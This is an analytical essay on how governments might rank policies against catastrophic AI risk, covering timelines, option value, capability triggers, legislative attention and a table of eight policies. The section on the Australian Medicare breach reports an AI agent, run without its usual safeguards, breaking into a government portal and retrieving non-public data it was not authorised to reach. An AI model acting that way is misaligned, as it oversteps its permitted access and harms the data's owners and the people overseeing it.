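Preparation time is the time between choosing a policy and when it takes effect. Suppose the decisive date is year 2, year 5 or year 12, with probabilities of 30%, 40% and 30%. A quick policy takes one year to prepare and removes 5% of the risk whichever date is right. A slow policy removes 12% but takes six years, so it helps only if the date is year 12.

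| Chance of year 2, 5 and 12 | Quick policy | Slow policy |
|---|---|---|
| 30%, 40%, 30% | 5% | 12% × 30% = 3.6% |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 5% | 12% × 70% = 8.4% |

The slow policy ranks higher if the probability that the danger comes in year 12 is above about 42% (5 ÷ 12). Two officials who agreed on everything the policies would do could still rank them in opposite orders if they had read different forecasts of when the danger will come.

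Preparing a policy faster can add almost as much value as introducing a new one. If the slow policy took four years to prepare instead of six, it would also be ready for year 5, and its value under the first set of probabilities would rise from 3.6% to 8.4%. That gain of 4.8 percentage points is almost as large as the benefit of the quick policy.

Delay hurts the two policies differently. If ministers put off both for two years, the quick one would miss the year-2 case and fall from 5% to 3.5%. The slow one would be ready in year 8 and lose nothing. In general:

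cost of a delay = share of the risk removed × chance that the decisive date falls within the delay

The period that matters starts when the policy would have been ready without the delay. A policy that takes a long time to prepare is therefore not always the most urgent one to start, although every delay would add some risk if the danger's possible dates were spread more smoothly.

These percentages are shares of the risk, and the risk is probably larger if the danger comes early, when everyone is unprepared. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if the decisive date is year 2, 5% if it is year 5 and 2% if it is year 12. On the second set of probabilities, where the slow policy had looked much better, each policy now lowers the total risk by about 0.17 percentage points.

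Forecasts imply very different discounts for delay. Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years keeps about 80% of its value. He guessed that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines. If Lifland and colleagues are right, and the decisive date is when AI outperforms top experts, a policy that took effect in January 2028 would already have lost 35–65% of its value.

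Ord warns ministers against picking whichever credible timeline suits them. He compares this to a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't. He thinks waiting for the experts to agree is no better, because they will probably keep disagreeing until the event happens.

### Spreading effort over time

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in a 2015 paper, *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time*, that dangers that may come soon deserve more effort than their probability suggests. Only people working now can help if the danger comes soon, whereas others will have years to work on it if it comes late.

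This can be put in numbers. Suppose the danger has a 20% chance of coming soon and an 80% chance of coming late. Governments will have spent $100 million on preparing for the early case and $1 billion on the late one, because they have longer to spend it. If the benefit of an extra dollar falls in proportion to the money already spent, then:

- Value of a dollar for the early case: 20% ÷ 100 million
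- Value of a dollar for the late case: 80% ÷ 1,000 million

The dollar does 2.5 times as much good in the early case, although that case is only a quarter as likely. Jones's spending model leads to a similar conclusion, with higher yearly spending when the danger is closer.

Some work is still better left until later, because the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) calls this "nearsightedness". Someone might spend ten years on a problem that turns out not to matter or that others would have solved anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

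Other work is worth more when it starts early:

- deciding which direction to take, since a wrong course costs more the longer it lasts
- training people and improving institutions, which then benefit for longer
- recruiting people and raising money, since both can grow
- research or construction in which each stage has to wait for the one before

Ord thought an hour of early recruiting might produce a hundred hours of later work. He gives the field of AI governance as an example of groundwork that takes years to produce results. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field, Ord did not know what "AI governance" meant. Ten years later, the field had hundreds of practitioners, and governments were competing to hire them.

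This suggests that a government should combine quick measures against the early danger with slow investments in people and institutions that would be useful against many dangers. But the argument for focusing on the early danger fails if nothing can be done in time. For example, money spent on a danger two years away is wasted if every useful measure takes three years. Cotton-Barratt also assumed that more people would work on the problem later, but they may not if the public loses interest.

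Betting too heavily on an early date also carries risks. Ord expects the world of 2035 to differ from today's in its leaders, its leading companies and perhaps its main AI technology. Export controls encourage China to make its own chips, and by then they would have had 13 years to backfire. People might no longer believe those who had warned of a disaster in 2027. He thinks governments do too little to prepare for an early danger, while specialists in AI risk may already do too much of this and too little slower work.

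### The value of keeping options open

Option value is the benefit of being able to choose later, with better information. It is largest when a wrong choice is hard to undo.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a danger from AI is real. A strict rule would bring 10 points of benefit if the danger is real and do 6 points of harm if it is not. The government will know which is true in two years, but by then it may be too late to act.

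| Choice | Chance that a later rule is in time | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | not needed | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| Wait without preparing | 30% | 5 × 30% = 1.5 |
| Wait and prepare | 70% | 5 × 70% = 3.5 |

Waiting is worse than acting if the government does nothing in the meantime, and better if it uses the time to prepare. Preparing is worth 2 points, minus its cost.

The result also depends on how hard the rule is to repeal. If the government could drop it after two years and limit the harm to 1 point, adopting it now would be worth 4.5, more than either kind of waiting. Writing an expiry date into the law might therefore do as much good as two years of preparation, provided most of the rule's harm would otherwise come after that date.

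Rules often stay in force after the reasons for them are gone. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost over $100 million to train. Months later, DeepSeek built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. If SB 1047 had become law, correcting its cost threshold would have required a new law.

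But legislatures that are slow to repeal bad laws also take a long time to pass good ones. In 2023, the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law.

### Radical Optionality

Winter and Bullock, of the research institute LawAI, propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend the time building the ability to regulate well. They start from four assumptions:

- AI could bring changes as large as those of the Industrial Revolution within ten years.
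- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do or how best to govern them.
- A technology with such military importance will need some government oversight.
- Building the institutions for this takes years, so it cannot wait until the systems exist.

They recommend these measures:

- **Information:** Companies would publish their safety policies and report more sensitive details privately to the government. Auditors would later check both. An abandoned US rule of this kind would have required about five companies to send one email every few months.
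- **Whistleblowers:** The law would protect employees who report a serious danger to a designated agency, even if nobody has broken a law.
- **Sharing:** Agencies, allied governments and companies would set up secure ways to exchange findings about risks.
- **Flexible rules:** An agency, rather than the legislature, would define which models a law covers, so that the definition could change quickly.
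- **Testing:** Congress would give the federal AI testing centre a permanent legal basis, more money and a wider mandate.
- **Security:** The government would write detailed standards for protecting model weights and could make them a condition of federal contracts.
- **Hiring:** Agencies would pay more, hire faster and keep a reserve of outside experts for emergencies.
- **State laws:** Congress would not block state AI laws until it had decided what should replace them.

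Winter and Bullock leave out new emergency powers because a government could use them to punish opponents or keep itself in office. One objection to their other proposals is that a regulator with more staff and information will look for things to regulate. They accept that this could happen and rely on elected politicians to prevent it. They also point out that a government with few experts may regulate more clumsily in an emergency.

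Expertise seems to be the most useful item because the others depend on it, as they do in the Federation of American Scientists' list. It is also hard to acquire at short notice, since private pay can exceed government salaries by orders of magnitude. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, with about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, spends far less than Winter and Bullock think rational.

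Their argument about cost is weaker. They say governments should spend almost unlimited money and political effort on these measures, because even a 5% chance of some benefit would justify the cost a thousand times over. Whether it would depends on the size of the benefit. At the earlier figure of $4.7 quadrillion for the death of everyone in the United States, a 5% chance of lowering the extinction risk by one in a million is worth about $235 million. If the reduction is one in a billion, it is worth $235,000, less than the cost of employing a few officials for a year. The argument also can't be used to rank the measures, because it would justify all of them.

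People who expect the decisive date in 2027 would also reject the advice to delay strict rules. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and also wants a pause. Winter and Bullock acknowledge that preparation may at some point no longer be enough, but they give no rule for recognising that point.

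### Commitments triggered by a measured capability

A capability-triggered commitment is such a rule. A government or company decides in advance to take a particular measure if AI reaches a specified level of capability. Winter and Bullock list these "if-then commitments" among their flexible rules, so the two approaches are compatible. But a trigger fixes the decision beforehand, while expertise and information help officials decide later.

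Triggers appeal to people who disagree about timelines. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 can accept a strict rule that applies only once the danger exists, because the rule would then impose no burden for decades.

Anthropic's safety policy shows how hard it can be to tell whether a trigger has been met. One of its thresholds is "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company crosses this threshold when its models improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the cause is plausibly AI rather than extra computing power or other inputs. In early November, Anthropic said in a stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's findings that it already had.

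Both readings are possible. METR's central estimate was about twice the earlier pace, right at the threshold, but its range ran from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR also measured mostly well-defined tasks, while the threshold refers to overall progress. If Tadepalli is right that extra computing power for experiments explains much of the speed-up, it is also harder to say whether the condition about causes is met. A company that wrote its own trigger can judge all these questions itself, and can rewrite the trigger if it doesn't like the answer.

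A law could give the decision to an independent body and name the tests in advance. Such a law would be harder to evade but also harder to correct. A badly chosen test could trigger an expensive rule for no reason or fail to trigger a necessary one.

### Fast progress, late warnings and slow legislatures

A rule is in time only if:

time to detect the danger + time to decide + time to put the rule into effect < time from the first measurable sign to the decisive date

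Suppose the first sign of a dangerous capability appears 20 months before the decisive date. The delays below are invented to show how the approaches work together. "Expertise" means trained staff, good information and existing legal powers.

| Months needed | Neither | Expertise only | Trigger only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the danger | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Decide on a rule | 18 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
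| Put it into effect | 12 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 36 | 14 | 18 | 5 |

At the normal pace, either approach alone is enough. If AI progress became twice as fast, the 20 months would shrink to 10, and only a government with both would act in time. A trigger that looks cautious at today's pace can therefore come too late if AI speeds up its own development. Setting the trigger at a lower capability would help, but would produce more false alarms.

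Late detection threatens both approaches. If the first sign went unnoticed for another eight months, the combined approach would take 13 months, still in time at the normal pace but too late at double speed. Expertise alone would take 22 months and a trigger alone 26, so both would fail even at the normal pace. Such delays are plausible. Winter and Bullock note that developers may not know at first what their own systems can do, and outsiders know less. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

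Reporting rules, audits and whistleblower protection are therefore worth having whichever approach a government prefers. A trigger can be no more reliable than the measurement it is based on, and these policies make a regulator more likely to see that measurement early.

Slow legislatures are a reason to prefer triggers, but only triggers that are already law. Their decision time in the table is zero on the assumption that the legislature has already voted. Winter and Bullock report that a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal to create a federal testing regime has had no serious chance of passing. A crisis might change that, but it could come after the decisive date. In the meantime, a government can take some steps without new legislation, such as hiring under existing powers and writing security standards into its contracts.

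If the decisive date is as early as 2027, a government should start with measures that take only months: voluntary reports, security standards, secure channels between agencies and contracts with outside experts. New agencies and training programmes would mostly help if the date is later.

### How rivalry shortens the time

Racing brings the decisive date closer because developers release systems sooner. It also sets a deadline for any plan that relies on being ahead. In August the AI Futures Project estimated the American lead over China at about seven months, so such a plan would have roughly that long to work.

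Theft could remove even that. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company soon trained a superhuman AI researcher, China could probably steal the training method and perhaps the model itself.

Slowing a race would also make other policies more valuable. In the example with three dates, suppose an agreement between rivals moved 20 percentage points of probability from the earlier dates to year 12. The slow policy would then remove 6% of the risk instead of 3.6%. A ranking based only on the agreement's direct effect on safety would leave out those 2.4 points and similar gains for every other slow policy.

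Some preparations become harder with each year of delay. The later a chip registry starts, the more unrecorded chips it has to find. Experts become more expensive as companies compete for them, and they would be scarcest in an emergency, when every government would want them at once. An agency that first handles secret reports during a crisis will probably make mistakes that would have done little harm earlier. Delay matters most for security, because no later policy can recover a stolen model.

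Ministers can, however, leave detailed rules for particular kinds of AI system until later without losing much, as long as they have already hired the people who will write them. Nine years before Ord wrote in March 2026, large language models did not exist, so any technical standard that a government had written then would have described the wrong kind of system.

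## Ranking policies when governments have little attention to give

A lack of money seldom stops a government from acting on a catastrophic risk. A law to protect whistleblowers at AI companies would cost the treasury almost nothing, but someone has to draft it, hold hearings on it and find time for a vote. A government can borrow more money and divide it among hundreds of programmes at once, but its ministers have only so many hours in a week, and a legislature can hold only one debate at a time in its main chamber.

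### How problems reach the top of the agenda

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why Washington takes up some problems and leaves others waiting for years. He concluded that the problems people notice, the proposals specialists work on, and the political mood develop mostly independently of one another, and that a major new policy becomes likely when all three come together. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. A disaster or an election can open one. Windows usually close quickly, because another problem comes up or because people think they have dealt with the current one. Advocates therefore often have a solution ready long before anyone asks for it.

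A policy can also reach the agenda with less attention. *The influence of conflict on agenda setting in the US Congress* (Lewallen, 2024) points out that legislators schedule some issues to come back at regular intervals so that they are sure to get some attention. The US Congress has passed a defence authorisation act every year since 1961, for example, and an AI measure that can go into that act needs much less attention than it would as a separate bill. Committees can study many issues at once, but a legislature has to narrow its attention to a few to make a decision. Political scientists call this step the "serial shift", and most bills never reach it.

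The result is long periods of little change with occasional large jumps. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) finds this pattern across American policymaking. In federal budgets, far more programmes get almost the same money as the year before than a bell curve would predict, and far more get very large increases or cuts. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, explain this by "disproportionate information processing", in which governments give warnings too little weight while they are busy with other things, then react strongly once they can no longer ignore them.

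In such a system, governments are likely to take a long time to act on a danger that grows steadily without a visible disaster, however large it is. This delay is in addition to individual officials' weak response to the size of a risk. The attention a policy needs therefore also depends on when someone proposes it. A bill that would take two years of persuasion in a quiet period might pass within weeks of a crisis.

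### How much attention catastrophic AI risk gets

Even modest measures can take most of a Congress to become law. Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) found in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* that several federal AI measures took over a year to go from proposal to law. The slowest, which set up a research fellowship on rivers and floods with AI as one possible topic, took 664 days. A Congress lasts about 730 days, and any bill it has not passed by then dies. The measure probably spent most of those 664 days waiting, as one would expect if problems have to wait for lawmakers' attention.

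Hung and colleagues also looked at which risks federal documents cover, using 684 documents from January 2020 to January 2026. The documents came from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). A document covers a risk in detail if it sets out specific measures against that risk, usually in a paragraph or more.

| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents that cover it in detail |
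|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Fraud and scams | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Unfair discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3% | 1 |
| Risks from many AI agents interacting | 9 | 1% | 1 |

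Federal policymakers do address some catastrophic risks, since more federal documents cover weapons in detail than discrimination. But they neglect others, above all loss of control and concentration of power. The 272 experts surveyed gave power centralisation almost the same average severity as weapons and cyberattacks, yet only one federal document covers it in detail, compared with 48 for weapons and cyberattacks.

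These counts are a rough guide to attention. The archive includes proposals that never became law, lists some sections of larger laws as separate documents, and leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. An AI model classified the documents and, according to MIT's notes on the data, it tends to find coverage where there is little, so even the low figures for loss of control may be too high. MIT's *AI Governance Map* also warns that the model applied the category "governance failure" incorrectly, so the table leaves that category out, although the model counted 267 documents as mentioning it. The data stop in January 2026, before most of the incidents that made AI a bigger political issue that year.

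### Benefit per unit of attention

Suppose a government's rule is to rank policies by expected benefit per unit of attention, where a unit could be a week of a minister's time or a day of debate. It has ten units this year and two policies to consider:

| Policy | Expected benefit | Attention needed | Benefit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Treaty | 60 | 10 | 6 |

The rule puts the reporting law first. But passing it leaves only six units, and the treaty needs ten. The government ends the year with a benefit of 30 when it could have had 60. Choosing the reporting law first would be right only if the other six units could go to policies worth more than 30 in total, or five per unit.

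Mathematicians call this the knapsack problem, after a hiker choosing what to pack. Ranking policies by benefit per unit of attention works well when each policy needs only a small part of the year, because little time is left unused. It can fail badly with treaties and major laws, which may take a whole year. Officials can avoid this by comparing complete packages of policies. A dozen policies can make only 4,096 packages, which a computer can check immediately. Officials can also fill the year from the top of the ranking, compare the total benefit with that of the single most valuable policy that would fit, and choose the better option. This simpler method picks the treaty here, and it always achieves at least half of the best possible benefit.

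The problem is less serious if work can carry over. A government that spent its six spare units on the treaty this year could finish it next year with four more, and would then have both policies. This is harder in a system where unfinished bills lapse.

The ranking also has to weight each policy's benefit by its chance of success, because a government can't recover the attention it gives to a failed proposal. If the treaty had a 40% chance of agreement and the reporting law a 90% chance of passing, their expected benefits would be 24 and 27, and the reporting law would rank first by either method.

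Governments also have several kinds of attention, which can't easily replace one another. An agency regulation may take officials a year but need no debate in the legislature, while a treaty needs the head of government's attention. A single ranking works if one kind of attention is much scarcer than the others. Otherwise, each package of policies has to fit within the limit on each kind.

### Measures that create attention

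Some measures increase the amount of attention governments can give. A legislature can set up a committee that deals only with AI, as Marsh proposes for Congress. Australia has such a committee, and its members questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney in October 2026 (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*). A permanent agency can keep working on a problem after news coverage fades. Australia appointed an online safety commissioner in 2015, and ten years later that office began enforcing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16.

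Extra attention is worth as much as the policies it makes possible. In the example, four extra units are worth 30, because the government can then have both the reporting law and the treaty. Three extra units are worth nothing, because they aren't enough for both.

Suppose a new committee takes four units to set up in the first year and adds four units every year after that, and each year offers another pair of policies like these two. In the first year the government has only six units left, so it passes the reporting law instead of the treaty and loses 30. In the second year it has 14 units and gains 30, which makes up the loss, and it gains another 30 each year after that. If the danger arrived after one year, setting up the committee would have been a mistake.

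This assumes that the committee spends its time on large risks. It might instead focus on deepfakes or data-centre electricity bills, which voters contact their representatives about more often, or take over work from existing committees. If only half of its extra attention went to catastrophic risk, it would add two units a year, which are worth nothing in this example. A narrow mandate would help, but it would also make the legislature less likely to approve the committee.

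### The Australian Medicare breach

In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally without the usual safeguards broke into an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information.

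The prime minister's office did not hear about the breach for 92 days. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice it, which its security team did in a review of billions of past runs. The company took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email a day and a half later, and the news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent.

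The government then moved quickly, setting up a taskforce and ordering a review. On 10 November, 52 days after the news reached his office, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced plans for an AI safety regulator. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would enforce mandatory standards on every frontier AI company operating in Australia. Companies would have to manage serious risks and quickly report incidents to the government, including "misaligned behavior" by their systems. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

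Albanese said the breach's direct implications were minor but called it "completely unacceptable". The official review by the prime minister's department, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, likewise found that the breach mattered less for its immediate effects than for what it revealed about Australia's readiness. The department called the breach a "galvanising opportunity" to prepare for larger incidents.

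Kingdon's theory fits the case well. The breach was a problem that everyone could understand, and the government was already working on national AI standards that could serve as the solution. But an announcement takes much less attention than a law. The legislation is due in 2027, and other issues could push it aside before then.

It is less clear whether the breach drew attention towards the largest risks. An agent that breaks into a system nobody told it to enter is a small example of loss of control. The proposed duty to report misaligned behaviour would also apply to more dangerous cases, and would help a regulator see warning signs earlier. PM&C recommended that agencies reassess other kinds of hazard, because AI could make many of them more likely or more severe.

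Much of the response, however, concerns cybersecurity and incident handling. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI took to send its email, but would not have made the company notice the breach sooner. The political debate also spread to data centre approvals and Australia's technology relations with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Nothing in the announced plans is aimed at engineered pandemics or concentration of power.

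Incidents seem to draw attention mainly to risks that resemble them. That helps with dangers that give small warnings first, as loss of control may do. But a government that only follows incidents will tend to neglect dangers whose first visible incident could be the catastrophe itself, such as the release of an engineered virus.

### Drafting laws before a crisis

Governments can influence how they use a crisis by preparing for it. Chatham House recommends "off-the-shelf" treaties and laws, drafted in advance and kept until politicians want them. Its main precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States led the writing of a full draft years before countries were ready to agree, so they could act quickly once they were.

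Chatham House advises countries to settle the scope, main duties and technical language of a draft treaty before a crisis. The draft should come in separate parts, because nobody knows which crisis will happen, and should rely on existing enforcement bodies where possible. Some preparations do not need a treaty. For example, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its existing crisis procedures to financial shocks caused by AI.

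Such drafts can rank very high because the crisis supplies most of the attention. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis that makes the treaty in the earlier example politically possible. Without a draft, governments have a 10% chance of agreeing on the treaty before the opportunity passes, and with one they have a 60% chance. The draft is worth 6 (60 × 20% × 50 percentage points). If writing it takes half a unit of attention, it is worth 12 per unit, more than either the reporting law or the treaty.

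Drafting laws in advance can also correct some of the bias towards recent events. After an incident, ministers will probably choose from proposals that are ready. If officials have drafted laws against the risks with the largest expected losses, governments could pass one after a moderate incident. Otherwise, whoever has a proposal ready will have more influence, including companies that want weak rules. But a draft that has little to do with the crisis may look opportunistic, and an old draft may no longer fit the technology.

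Chatham House also wants emergency powers that take effect automatically under conditions set in advance. These would let a government demand data from companies, temporarily restrict some uses of AI and contact other governments through agreed channels. Winter and Bullock left such powers out of their plan because a government could abuse them. Chatham House would subject them to courts and strict transparency. Those limits may or may not hold in an emergency, but legislators are likely to write better ones beforehand, when they are calm and don't know who will be in office.

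Preparing people matters as much as writing plans. Chatham House suggests giving AI safety institutes a formal role in crises, forming rapid-response teams with allied countries, and holding regular exercises. After the Medicare breach, PM&C found that Australia had good procedures for attacks by malicious hackers, but that they were not designed for an incident like this one, and that the rest of government did not learn of the wider implications early enough. An exercise might have exposed that weakness without a breach.

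### Whether talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Some critics want catastrophe to get less attention. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because they worried that speculation about extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, such as bias and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) replied that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to discuss extinction, but the discussion may still take attention away from present problems.

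Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested how news about AI affects public concern. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 3,000 in each of the first two and 4,800 in the third. All were American except 1,500 Britons in the second. Participants read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated outcomes AI could cause by how likely they were or how much they would matter.

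Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines also raised, rather than lowered, ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though chance could explain the second rise once the researchers corrected for the number of effects they tested.

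In the second experiment, however, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed the usual standard for significance after the same correction. In the larger third experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems fair. In all three experiments, people worried more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

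A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that spends an afternoon on rogue AI can't spend the same afternoon on discrimination. Whether present harms lose attention depends mainly on whether the total attention given to AI is fixed. Suppose a government spends two units of time on AI, one on present harms and one on catastrophes. If talk of catastrophe raises the total to four and catastrophes take three, present harms still get one unit. If the total stays at two and catastrophes take one and a half, present harms are left with half a unit. The experiments measured people's concern just after they had read some headlines, so they don't show which of these happens in a legislature.

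Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to increase total attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who tested messages about AI in 2025, argue that such warnings have not led to lasting public pressure. They find that concern rises more when people hear about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. But attention won by talking about jobs may lead to policies on jobs rather than on catastrophes.

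Policies that serve both purposes avoid much of this conflict. Incident reports can reveal fraud as well as loss of control, and whistleblower protection covers employees who know about either. Better security protects personal data today and could keep a dangerous model away from terrorists. Federal documents already mention security flaws more than any other risk, so stronger security rules would have something to build on. A ranking should count all of these benefits. Suppose a reporting law and a policy aimed only at catastrophes each need five units of attention. If the law is worth 20 for catastrophes and 15 for present harms, it brings seven per unit, compared with six for the other policy if that is worth 30.

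Supporters of the two causes can also combine their votes, which may reduce the attention needed. But a government that only adopted measures serving both causes would miss some of the most valuable ones, such as vaccine stockpiles or a treaty on superintelligence, because they do little about discrimination or fraud.

### What voters want and who should decide

By late 2026, most Americans thought AI was developing too fast. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of US adults said so, including majorities of both parties, and 8% said it was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These answers don't show how much people would give up for more safety, or whether AI would change their vote. Someone who tells a pollster they are very concerned about extinction may still choose a candidate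 because of rents or hospitals.

This leads to a democratic objection to the ranking rule, which is that voters should decide what a government works on, rather than experts with estimates of expected loss. The estimates vary widely, and the people who make them are unelected and often more worried than the public. A ranking also contains moral choices that look like arithmetic, such as how much weight to give foreigners or people not yet born. If voters care more about discrimination than about a small chance of disaster, a minister who overrules them because of the ranking is imposing other people's values.

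Lobbying, incidents and the legislative calendar, not voters, now decide much of what a government takes up. Although 64% of Americans say AI is moving too fast, this has not led Congress to slow it down. An open ranking could bring the agenda closer to what voters want by showing them which policies their representatives had passed over.

Voters may also want the size of a risk to count for more than their first reactions suggest. The most common view among the people Toma and Bell asked was that a programme's value should grow in proportion to its benefit, and ranking policies by expected loss would apply that principle more consistently than most people do unaided. In Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment, people rated the impact of AI's existential risks about the same as that of its immediate harms. Some may have meant it, but others might change their answers if they saw the numbers of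 deaths side by side.

The objection is stronger where people disagree about values. Forecasts cannot settle how much a future generation should count, or whether saving 5,000 lives for certain is better than a small chance of saving millions. Elected politicians should make those choices, and they can do so openly if officials give them several rankings, each with its moral assumptions written at the top. Voters can then judge the assumptions. A policy near the top of every ranking needs little further argument, but a minister who picks one that is high in only one ranking will have to defend the values that ranking assumes.

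## A worked ranking of real policies

Policy B, the catastrophe policy in the earlier example, looked four times better than Policy A before the government considered rivals, timing and attention. Under moderate assumptions about these, it looks half as good as Policy A. Real policies can change rank just as easily, though a few stay near the top or bottom whatever a government assumes.

### The two-policy example with every correction

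Policy A halves an ordinary harm and saves 5,000 lives. Policy B removes 2% of a 1% chance that 100 million people will die, which saves 20,000 lives in expectation. Suppose rivals' reactions remove half of B's benefit, B has a 50% chance of coming too late, and B needs twice as much attention as A.

| Step | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lives saved | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| After rivals react | 5,000 | 10,000 |
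| After the chance of being too late | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Per unit of attention | 5,000 | 2,500 |

The two policies tie on lives saved, and A is twice as good per unit of attention. Changing one assumption can reverse this:

| Change | Lives saved by B | Per unit of attention |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is 4%, not 1% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Verification keeps 90% of the benefit, not half | 9,000 | 4,500 |
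| B is certain to be in time | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| B needs no more attention than A | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the risk is 4%, B is clearly ahead on both measures. With better verification, B saves almost twice as many lives as A but still ranks slightly lower per unit of attention. B would rank higher than A if it needed less than 1.8 times A's attention.

In this example, the share of the benefit that survives rivals' reactions and the chance of being in time both start at 50%, so raising either to its maximum of 100% would only double B's value. Estimates of the risk itself differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Better verification can therefore move a policy ahead of a close competitor, but a disagreement about the size of the risk can outweigh every other correction.

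Correcting for the optimiser's curse would lower B's value further. The earlier correction cut its estimate from 20,000 lives to 3,800, and adjusting for rivals and timing would leave 950. The correction depends on a guess about how much comparable policies achieve, so a government could reasonably show B's value both with and without it.

### Eight policies compared

The table below compares eight policies from the US government's point of view. The ranges in the columns marked "illustrative" are rough judgements. A week of attention means a week of a minister's or legislative committee's working time.

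| Policy | Main risk | Evidence of effect | Benefit lost if rivals carry on (illustrative) | Preparation time (illustrative) | Weeks of attention (illustrative) | Legal status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling of synthetic media | Fraud, false information | Experiments show small effects | 30–70% | 1–2 years | 2–6 | Required in California and China |
| Reporting duties for frontier developers | Most AI risks, indirectly | Under a year of use, with one important miss | 0–20% | 3–15 months | 3–10 | Laws in three US states |
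| Government testing capacity | Most AI risks, indirectly | Tests reveal capabilities; effect on harm unmeasured | 0–20% | 3–24 months | 1–5 | Testing centre exists; tests voluntary |
| Protection of model weights | Misuse, theft by rivals | Known security methods; present defences weak | 10–60% | 6 months to 5 years | 2–8 | EU duty; disclosure in California |
| DNA synthesis screening | Engineered epidemics | Expert forecasts; some AI designs get through | 20–50% | 1–2 years | 3–8 | Mostly voluntary in the US |
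| Chip registry and verification research | Races, secret training | Arms-control precedents only | 40–90% | 1–5 years | 4–12 | Proposed |
| Export controls | Loss of the American lead | Slow a rival's computing; effect on safety disputed | Could exceed 100% | Weeks to months | 2–6 a year | In force and often revised |
| Negotiated limit on superintelligence | Loss of control | Arms-control precedents only | 80% to over 100% | 2–10 years | 50–200 | No treaty |

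These policies differ more in how much attention they need than in how much money they need. The US testing centre has had a budget of around $10 million a year, and its British counterpart about ten times that. Companies would pay for most of the reporting and security. Export controls cost the government little but can be expensive for industry. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in early 2025 after Washington restricted sales of its H20 chip to China. A limit on superintelligence would require the largest sacrifice, because countries would give up whatever benefits the forbidden systems could have brought.

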